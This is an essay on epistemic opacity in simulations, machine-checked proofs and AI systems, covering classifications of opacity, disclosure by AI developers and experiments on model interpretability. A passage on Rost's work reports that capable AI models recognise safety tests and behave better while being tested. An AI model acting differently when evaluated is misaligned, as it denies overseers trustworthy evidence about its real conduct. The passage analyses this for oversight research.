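In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) tried to repair the definition by treating a simulation as an argument. The model and the starting conditions are its premises, the output is its conclusion, and the relevant elements are the steps between them. The simulation is opaque to anyone who can't access all the steps and check that each one is correct. Beisbart agrees that this avoids the dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however large or small the steps are.

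Durán and Formanek imagine someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". The program isn't opaque to its author, who can justify every step. In a longer program, each step may be just as easy to justify, but there are too many for a person to justify them all.

Access roughly addresses missing information, and surveying roughly addresses complexity, but someone can lack access to a process even when no information is missing. Durán and Formanek suggest that someone may lack access because the computer produces and discards steps too fast to follow. Those steps could still be recomputed from the program and its input. Information is missing only if the run also depended on something that nobody recorded, such as the exact moment when a message arrived from another machine.

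The philosopher Julian Newman blames opacity on bad engineering. He argues that programmers can avoid it by dividing software into well-designed modules, which make errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that modules also create opacity, because they work by hiding details. For example, a programmer can use a module to sort a list without seeing how the module does it. Good modules reduce how much a programmer has to think about at once, but not how many steps someone would have to check in a run.

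Checking one run of a program doesn't check the whole program. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, emphasise how often programs branch, doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. A program with 300 independent two-way branches has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Symons and Horner argue that this limits the usual statistical methods for estimating how often something goes wrong.

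Durán and Formanek nevertheless think that scientists can be justified in trusting opaque simulations. A scientist can test the program on problems with known answers, see whether its results hold under small changes in the assumptions, check how well similar programs have performed and consult experts. People trust many instruments for similar reasons. These checks give scientists good reason to believe the sea-level figure without showing why it is 0.44 metres and not, say, 0.32.

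### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart argues that even someone who could check every step might find a simulation opaque. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. At one step, a variable rises above 1 because, one step earlier, it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not realise that the earlier ones explain the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if the computer had made a particular mistake.

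Susan has all the facts about the run. Her problem is complexity, and checking the steps one at a time hasn't solved it. An unlimited reasoner with the same facts could repeat the computation with the mistake included and see what changed.

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The sea-level prediction shows why he includes both knowing and understanding. One explanation of the 0.44 metres describes the electrical state of the computer's hardware, and another describes the calculations it performed. Both contain far too much detail for a person to know. But a climate scientist can know a third explanation, that the model's equations lead from its starting state to that rise. This requires knowing the equations and the starting state, and having good evidence that the program solves the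 equations accurately enough.

Understanding the result is much harder. Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, takes it to require reasoning about similar cases. A scientist who understood the prediction could say how the sea-level rise would change if the model treated clouds differently, and what would have to be different for the rise to be 0.32 metres. Nobody can solve the model's equations exactly, so no formula gives these answers, and an approximate solution takes too many calculations to do by hand.

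Climate scientists do change the treatment of clouds and run the program again, but this can be slow. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Scientists who run many variations may also develop a feel for the model, though he thinks this mostly lets them make rough predictions, such as that rainfall will increase, without knowing by how much.

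Faster computers weaken the objection about time, but a new run may only produce another result that needs explaining. In 2007 a group of climate scientists changed several settings in a version of the model and found that some of its results hardly changed. They now knew what would happen under different conditions but not why, and they wrote that explaining this would be the next stage of their work.

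Beisbart assumes that the scientists have just set up the simulation and know its variables, its model and how the program implements the model. They therefore have most of the information they need, and the remaining difficulty comes mainly from complexity. But his definition of opacity doesn't mention complexity or any other cause, because simulations are hard to understand for several reasons and he thinks it a mistake to build one of them into the meaning of "opaque". In his sense, opacity is the difficulty of understanding, and missing information and complexity are two possible causes of it.

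### Opaque even to Laplace's demon

In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke separate these causes further by imagining a much more capable observer, Laplace's demon. Their main example is ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists there simulate proton collisions and how the resulting particles would affect the detector. The simulation may use around a million lines of code in several languages, which could become a hundred million lines when translated into machine instructions. No person will ever review them all, but the demon could do so easily.

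Boge and Grünke call the simulation's opacity *contingent* because it depends on the abilities of whoever studies it. They call opacity *fundamental* only when no agent of any kind could ever fully know the process. The three definitions differ in whose knowledge they concern and at what time.

| Kind of opacity | Who lacks some relevant knowledge? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a particular agent | at a particular time |
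| Essential | an agent with particular abilities | always |
| Fundamental | every possible agent | always |

Fundamental opacity may not exist, but Boge and Grünke offer a possible example from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have exact velocities. According to the theory, no possible experiment could reveal some of these exact velocities, so the opacity would come from missing information.

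Humphreys might not accept that the demon tells us much about people, because he argued that human beings can't, even in principle, have unlimited memory or compute arbitrarily fast, just as they can't in principle see atoms. But the demon is still useful for finding out what causes the opacity.

Contingent opacity can also come from missing information rather than complexity. If a company seals a device, its users lack information about how it works, but the device is only contingently opaque because someone could open it. The ATLAS simulation may combine the two obstacles. Many people contributed pieces of code, and Boge and Grünke describe the documentation as usually sloppy. The demon could work out exactly what each piece does, but perhaps not why a programmer chose a particular setting ten years ago.

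Boge and Grünke also distinguish between opacity caused by complexity and opacity caused by the method used to build a system. They discuss a neural network that physicists trained to pick out signs of new particles. The network is complex, with five inner layers of 300 units each and so 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, paths through them. They think the training adds another kind of opacity. Scientists repeatedly adjust a simulation themselves, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights, so it becomes unclear how the network achieved its success. By the reasoner test this is still complexity, because the demon could follow the training too. But someone chose each part of the simulation and may have had a reason, while nobody chose the individual weights.

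Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from an agent's limits, and that improving the agent wouldn't reduce it. The one-time pad shows that this kind of opacity is possible, because an eavesdropper without the key can't read the message, however clever they are. The claim is harder to defend for a deterministic program whose code and inputs are all public, since a sufficiently capable agent could work out everything it does. The difficulty of understanding such a program comes from the mismatch between its size and the reader's memory, not from its size alone, and changing either would help.

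### From four colours to Lean

The idea of surveying a computation comes from an argument about mathematical proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain it. So no map needs a fifth colour.

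In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof *surveyable* if it "can be definitively checked by members of the mathematical community" by hand. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof isn't surveyable, because no human being could do the computer's part in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements with a computer's help. Tymoczko and Teller disagreed about whether checking something with a tool counts as checking it yourself. Similarly, Beisbart leaves open whether a scientist and the computer running a simulation count as a single agent.

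The proof isn't a case of missing information on either view. A mathematician could have the program and the complete list of arrangements and still be unable to check them all by hand. Even if Teller is right that Appel and Haken surveyed the proof, Susan's case shows that surveying every step isn't enough for understanding.

By 2026 computers could check entire proofs and find many of them. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a program can check each step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such checks as a much stronger guarantee of correctness when a small, trusted program does them. The paper also describes an AI proof that mathematicians could understand. After an AI system solved a prominent open problem, a group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked the proof, simplified it and explained how it related to earlier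 work.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to understand. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. The function is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its main library declared their "full confidence" in the proof.

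Alpöge published no explanation for people to read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and that it was 60,000. Reading the Lean code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take nearly 600 days. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

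Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and have every step of the proof, but they don't understand why it is true. The difficulty is almost entirely complexity, and they may not lack any concepts either. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected such a problem to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields, but reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the way the chess computer Deep Blue searched through possible moves.

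### What a proof is for

Some philosophers think a proof nobody understands lacks something essential. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. Ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can follow them and find the problems. At least in principle, a reader can also check a proof without relying on anyone's word.

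Formal proofs give people some of that independence even when they don't understand the proofs. McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs from a large set of AI results that OpenAI had released and checked that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. This kind of check requires trusting the checking program but not the company. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger for ideas, because passing such a check doesn't give anyone a new idea to use elsewhere. Their argument is about what mathematicians should want from a proof and doesn't cast doubt on the hypothesis.

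Many mathematicians also care more about the ideas. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter that called solving problems only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which quotes the letter, compared which earlier results AI and human proofs rely on. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. AI and human proofs were also more likely to differ on results with more complex proofs, so readers may find the AI's approach least familiar in the proofs they need most help with.

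In August, three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. He described checking as only one stage of the work. Someone must also explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians must absorb it into their own work, and the result should eventually reach textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

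Tao also noted that even a complete, well-written proof may leave something out. Human authors tend to slow down at the difficult steps, with an apology or an unusually careful argument, which shows readers where to pay attention. AI writing can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas current AI systems reveal little about how they found a solution. Readers can't always recover that history from the finished proof. They don't need this missing information to check the result, but it might help them understand it.

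Faster checking won't solve this problem and may make it worse. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) expects libraries of machine-checked proofs to grow faster than anyone can read them. It also says it isn't clear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members had read.

Some of the complexity may come from the proofs rather than the theorems. Alpöge said of the Riemann proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 earlier projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. Proving each repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. The AI proofs had achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% in Lean's main library. Without their intermediate claims, 40% of the AI proofs would have been shorter, compared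 with 13% in the library. But most of the AI proofs' extra length came from relying more on commands that make Lean fill in steps automatically, so length alone is a poor guide to how hard the main argument is to follow.

There may also be a shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who had worked on the hypothesis for more than a decade, responded to Anthropic's announcement by releasing a human-written proof of fewer than 1,000 pages. If that proof is correct, mathematicians could learn why the hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's 17 million lines.

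## Which kinds of opacity does disclosure cure?

Disclosure cures opacity when somebody has the missing facts and the people who receive them can use them. It does little about complexity. Mathematicians have all of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but don't yet understand it. Several writers have therefore classified opacity by its cause and looked for a remedy for each.

### Burrell's spam filter

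The best-known classification of opacity is in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) by Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society. She gave three reasons why people may not know how an algorithm reached a decision. Its owner may keep it secret. They may be unable to read code. Or the algorithm may come from *machine learning*, in which a program finds patterns in data, and may weigh thousands of features at once in a way that doesn't match how people reason.

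Disclosure cures opacity caused by secrecy, because secrecy is a cause of missing information. People who can't read code need education or an expert's help. A mismatch between how an algorithm works and how humans reason is a form of complexity, and it calls for a simpler algorithm or an explanation that picks out what matters.

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a simple spam filter, a program that learns a weight for each word in a vocabulary. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the weights are 0.5 for "our", 0.4 for "click", 0.3 for "dollar" and −0.6 for "meeting". An email with "our", "click" and "dollar" scores 1.2, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.6, and the email gets through.

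Publishing the code of an email filter that adds up word weights reveals very little, because the weights come from training and the owner would have to disclose them too. A reader who has both the code and the weights can work out the result for any email and the effect of changing any word, so they can understand a single decision quite well.

People who can see a spam filter's word weights may still not know why the words have those weights. In Burrell's example, some of the heaviest weights belonged to mundane words such as "our" and "click". People recognise spam by its type, such as a stranger's offer to share a fortune in return for a small fee, and can say what is suspicious about it. The filter treats an email as an unordered collection of words, and no part of the filter corresponds to a type of fraud. Training also sets all the weights together, so the weight of "our" depends partly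 on which other words tend to appear with it. Burrell argued that even when the code is clear and the data are readable, their interaction can be hard to follow.

Someone with unlimited reasoning ability could use a spam filter's training emails to trace how every weight arose. An ordinary reader with the same emails would struggle because the process is complex, and without the emails would also lack information. In more powerful filters, the effect of one word depends on which others are present, so a simple list of weights can't show what changing a word would do.

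Disclosure could also help spammers, who could add "meeting" to every email if they knew the weights. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) includes preventing such gaming among the motives for secrecy, along with protecting intellectual property and hiding unlawful behaviour.

### What counts as access?

Burrell kept secrecy and complexity apart, but some later classifications combine them. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish access, link and semantic opacity. *Access opacity* is difficulty in finding a system's relevant parts and working out what each one does. It can come from the owner's secrecy, the observer's lack of skill or the system's complexity, so it covers all of Burrell's forms. *Link opacity* is a lack of information connecting a model to what scientists use it to study. *Semantic opacity*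 concerns the meaning of what a system has learned.

"Access" covers so much that knowing someone lacks it doesn't settle whether disclosure would help. For example, a developer may withhold training data, which disclosure would cure, or release so much that nobody can check it, in which case the obstacle is complexity. Facchini and Termine consider it practically impossible to establish afterwards which data influenced a system that learned from an open environment such as the web, so the developer may have no complete record to disclose. Developers also convert data into forms that suit a neural network but mean nothing to people. The conversion is often irreversible, so the original information is lost unless someone kept a copy.

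Facchini and Termine also object to calling some kinds of program transparent without asking who wants to know what. Computer scientists usually consider a decision tree, a series of simple questions, transparent and a neural network opaque. But a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find both equally opaque, because neither describes the mechanism, and publishing every branch of the tree wouldn't change that. In research on human vision, by contrast, some scientists find neural networks more transparent than programs with written rules, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could carry out the task.

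### Eight sources of opacity

Mann and colleagues divide opacity more finely, into eight sources. They don't rate disclosure as a remedy for each one, but their descriptions suggest the answers in the last column.

| Source | Example | Suggested remedy | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional concealment | secret credit-scoring formula | law, reverse engineering, open-source software | yes |
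| Lost knowledge | old program that no employee understands | reverse engineering, replacement | only if records survive |
| Missing skills | code in front of someone who can't read it | education, explanations for laypeople | no |
| Missing tools | network that nobody can yet visualise | building the tools | no |
| Lacking resources | analysis that needs too much computing time | more resources, simpler methods | no |
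| Dependence on other experts | programmer using someone else's module | collaboration, trustworthy institutions | a little |
| Complexity | network with millions of weights | simplification | a little |
| Foreign representation | image patterns that mean nothing to people | translation into human concepts, new concepts | no |

Lost knowledge differs from secrecy because nobody is holding anything back. Many businesses still run programs written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, but the programmers who know it are retiring. A company can publish its code, and anyone who learns COBOL can work out what the program does. But if a line was added because of a tax rule that ended decades ago, and nobody wrote that down, the company can't disclose the reason.

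When people can't understand a system because they lack a tool, the problem is usually complexity. A neural network's weights may be public, but people can do little with millions of numbers until someone builds a program that finds and displays the patterns in them.

Disclosure can even make opacity worse. Mann and colleagues point out that a lot of surrounding material can obscure a simple fact, and they count this as concealment when someone does it on purpose. Suppose a court orders a company to produce one safety memo and the company hands over two million documents. The memo is among them, but the court may not have time to find it.

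When a system is opaque, Mann and colleagues suggest asking first whether anybody is hiding it, and then whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, everyone else probably lacks skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the likely causes include complexity and foreign representation. This order makes sense because elaborate explanations are unnecessary when the system's owner could simply publish the answer.

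### When the missing facts are about the world

Even a fully disclosed model can leave scientists without the facts they need about what they are studying. The philosopher Emily Sullivan made this point in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), where she asked when scientists can use a machine-learning model to understand something in the world, such as a disease. She argued that they are often limited by *link uncertainty* rather than by the model's complexity. Facchini and Termine quote a definition under which link uncertainty is greater the more a model "fails to be empirically supported and adequately linked to the target phenomena".

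A model can be completely transparent and still not explain what happens in the real world. Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people from two groups occupy squares on a board and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Anyone can follow each move, but the model explains why a particular city is segregated only if there is evidence that its residents chose their homes in roughly this way.

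One of Sullivan's main cases is a neural network that researchers at Stanford University trained on about 129,000 photographs to recognise skin cancer. In 2017 they reported that it performed about as well as 21 dermatologists. Nobody could follow how it classified a photograph, but doctors already had good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous. Sullivan therefore thought the network could contribute to understanding. She contrasted it with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its designers suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth, but it might have been responding to grooming or the angle of the camera. Both networks are complex, so complexity can't explain the difference between the cases.

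Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that a poor understanding of a neural network does limit scientists who want to *explain* something with it. The skin-cancer case supports this reply. Members of the Stanford team later noticed that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so rulers and cancer tend to appear together in photographs.

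The evidence that a lesion's appearance matters was therefore not enough. Scientists also needed to know that the network was responding to the lesion and not to something beside it, and the network's complexity made this hard to check. They could compare its answers for the same lesion with and without a ruler, without knowing anything about its internals, but only once someone had thought of rulers. Sullivan is right that better knowledge of the network can't replace evidence about skin cancer, but complexity can make it hard to tell which evidence is missing.

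Mann and colleagues treat link opacity as a result of complexity combined with foreign representation, so they don't list it as a separate source. This seems wrong for Schelling's model, which has neither. They also recommend learning more about the phenomenon as one way to reduce link opacity, which suggests that the problem isn't always in the model.

Facchini and Termine add that machine-learning models usually capture correlations and often leave out causes. For example, a model might predict lung cancer from stained fingers because smoking causes both. Someone who knew every weight could say how the prediction would change for a person with clean fingers, but washing wouldn't lower anyone's risk. Knowing what would change the prediction helps someone understand the model, but understanding the disease requires knowing what would change the risk.

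### Is inscrutability an excuse?

If a bank refuses someone a credit card and says only that "the system" decided, the bank may be able to find out why. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this *shallow opacity*, because whoever runs the system could end it. In *standard opacity*, the bank's experts don't know the reasons either. In *deep opacity*, they have no way to find them out. Disclosure cures shallow opacity, but a bank can't disclose reasons it doesn't know.

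In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that such a bank is still answerable for its system. Somebody chose the system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough, and they should be able to explain why. Kroll thinks people who say they can't understand an algorithm are thinking about it "too mechanistically". Advertising companies may struggle to say why one person saw one advertisement, but they know what their systems are for and measure whether people click. Aircraft are also very complex, yet their makers can give strong guarantees of safety.

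Kroll concedes that systems built by machine learning are generally hard to understand mechanistically, but he calls their inscrutability a choice by the people who control them. He calls it "malpractice" when developers apply machine learning to data without asking what the results should capture and the system causes harm. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants usually repay their loans. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily change them, so Kroll thinks a proper review should reject the model even if the correlation is strong.

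Kroll would have developers disclose their assumptions, their design choices and their reasons for considering a system adequate, rather than explain every decision. This is promising because such a document can be short enough to read, and it exposes developers who have no good reasons. But it mostly gives readers grounds to trust the system, much like the checks that Durán and Formanek recommend for simulations. For example, a lender's test results may show that a model works well for typical applicants without showing why it works or what it will do with an unusual one.

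Test results are also less useful if a system behaves differently during testing. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that the most capable AI models already do this, which makes disclosure less effective. Rost extends Burrell's classification to six forms of opacity that affect the people who oversee AI.

| Form | Illustration | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
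| Proprietary | sentencing tool protected as a trade secret | yes |
| Complexity | regulator with over 1,250 medical devices to oversee | partly |
| Regulatory | technical standards for "fairness" that voters never debated | partly |
| Epistemic | AI abilities, which inspectors can't count like centrifuges | no |
| Adversarial | model that detects tests and adjusts its behaviour | no |
| Self-referential | company that designs and judges its own safety tests | no |

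The sentencing tool is COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It did only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess its method if the company published it. The US Food and Drug Administration could also review any one of the medical devices, but it has too few staff to keep up with all of them. Regulators can review the riskiest devices first, though Rost notes that this leaves others unreviewed.

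Rost draws the main boundary between epistemic and adversarial opacity, arguing that better arrangements can improve what overseers see in the first four forms. The table's "no" for epistemic opacity doesn't fit this well. Rost explains that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Testers are therefore in a similar position to someone with one of Moore's sealed machines, who can never rule out that it will behave differently after the last test.

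On adversarial opacity, Rost cites evidence that leading models could recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. More test results won't help an evaluator much if the model behaved better than usual in all of them. Rost adds that even full access to the weights and training records might not reveal how the model will act in ordinary use. But someone with unlimited reasoning ability could use the weights to work out what the model would do with any input, inside or outside a test. So once an evaluator has the weights, much of the remaining obstacle is complexity.

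Self-referential opacity is partly a problem of power, which disclosure alone doesn't solve. If an AI company published everything about its safety tests, outsiders could fully understand the tests and still have no authority to block a release.

Kroll and Rost disagree less than they seem to. Kroll relies heavily on testing, which is a weaker remedy when models can recognise tests. But Kroll could reply that developers who can't test a model reliably have no good grounds for considering it fit for use, and are responsible if they release it anyway. Overseers may be unable to find something out even though the developer is to blame. Rost offers the classification only as a hypothesis, because one person rated just six cases and the most capable models in the sample also had the weakest institutions overseeing them.

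### What AI developers withhold

Leading AI developers could disclose much of what they keep from the public, because they already have the information or could measure it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks such disclosure for *foundation models*, large models that people can adapt to many uses. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The edition covers flagship models from 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

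Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

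Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data. Eight of the 13 earned no points in this area, which covers the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported how much computing power the final training run took. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. By contrast, every company published its terms of use and a log of changes.

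Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits and competition, but these pressures can't explain why companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that went into its model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. The researchers conclude that companies' own choices matter a great deal, which supports Kroll's view in the case of secrecy. Effort also affected the scores, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better.

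No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. If a test question was in the training data, a correct answer may reflect memory rather than skill. Without knowing the overlap, outsiders can't tell which of these a high score reflects, however clearly the company describes the test. As with Sullivan's link uncertainty, the missing evidence is about what a result means, but here the company could supply it.

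Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the developer has disclosed anything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26 on the Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Newer releases haven't reversed the trend. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 models or groups of models, looking only at *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. Between successive releases from the same developer, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. For example, Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the sources of the training data and the share from each, but later Llama reports gave no equivalent list.

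In this audit, models with only their weights available averaged 5.2 points out of 24. Models whose developers also released training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it averaged 16.1, though some of that gap is due to how Islam and Zaman defined the groups. None of the more open developers adequately reported the mix of languages in their data. But someone who obtained or rebuilt the data could count the languages, so the information isn't missing, though it takes work to extract.

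## How much complexity can people handle when nothing is hidden?

Even when people have every relevant fact, without tools they can handle only about four variables that all affect one another. In one experiment, people who could see a model's eight weights were slightly worse at predicting its output than people who couldn't see any. Educated adults also misread graphs with only two lines, though this is because they lack an idea that makes the graphs easy to read.

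### Two features or eight

The most direct test of the two obstacles comes from Microsoft Research. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The experiments varied missing information and complexity separately. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only a box labelled "model". Some had a model that used two features of each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it priced a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet at $840,000.

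The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same weights for bathrooms and floor area as the other model. They picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Every participant saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

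The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. After practising on ten apartments, four groups guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction and estimated the real price themselves. The fifth group had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate |
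|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing participants the model's weights reduced their error in guessing its prediction by $74,000 when it used two features, but increased the error by $22,000 when it used eight. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern.

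Both groups that saw the weights had everything they needed to calculate the prediction on the screen, so someone with unlimited reasoning ability would have made no errors in either group. The obstacle was therefore complexity, although the calculation took only eight multiplications and a sum. Participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to do the arithmetic. The experiment shows how much complexity people will deal with in a short online task, which may be less than they could manage if they had to.

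The groups with hidden weights still had some information, because they had seen the model's predictions for the ten practice apartments. The two-feature model had only three unknown numbers, and a good reasoner who guessed that the model was a weighted sum could have estimated them fairly well. The eight-feature model had nine unknown numbers, which are much harder to estimate from ten rounded prices. Hiding the weights therefore removed more information about the larger model.

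### Why the transparent eight-feature model did worst

Among the people who had a model, those who saw all eight weights did worst on all three measures in the table. They had everything that the group who saw only two weights had, plus six weights that made no difference to the rounded predictions, so they could have done just as well by ignoring those six. But nobody told them the model could be simplified this way, and finding out would have taken more work than most people would do for a few dollars.

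The researchers offer another possible reason. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have taken this for a mistake and trusted the model less.

The researchers *pre-registered* their main hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient test afterwards. They didn't pre-register the comparison between the transparent eight-feature model and the other three. They made it after seeing the results of all four experiments, so it deserves more caution. The result for guessing the model's predictions is very strong in the first two experiments. The other two differences are small. For example, the groups that had a model differed by at most $16,000 in the accuracy of their own estimates, or about 1% of the average price.

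### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Understanding a model might help people know when to trust it. The researchers predicted that people would follow the transparent two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Following it would have been wise for ordinary apartments, because its average error was about $178,000, well below that of any group of participants. But people's estimates differed from the model's predictions by almost the same amount on average, $155,000 with the transparent two-feature model and $151,000 with the hidden eight-feature one.

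The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used a more sensitive measure called *weight of advice*. This is how far someone moves from their first estimate after seeing the model's prediction, divided by the distance between that estimate and the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the researchers found no significant difference between the transparent two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

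The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in only 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5 million because each bathroom added $350,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The group that saw the transparent two-feature model, which had been the best at predicting the model's prices, valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average. The other three groups' averages ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million.

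The second experiment produced the same result for this apartment. The result was less clear for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. In the planned test, the groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the real price.

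Two explanations might account for these results. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who understood the two-feature model had guessed a price close to its inflated prediction, so they had a worse anchor. The other explanation is *information overload*, in which the extra figures on the screen distract people from the apartment's strange layout. Either could explain why the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model.

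The fourth experiment therefore removed the guessing step. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its weights either shown or hidden. Some also saw a red "outlier focus" message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again corrected the model's mistake less if they could see its weights. The message made people correct the mistake more, and among those who saw it, the researchers found no significant difference between shown and hidden weights.

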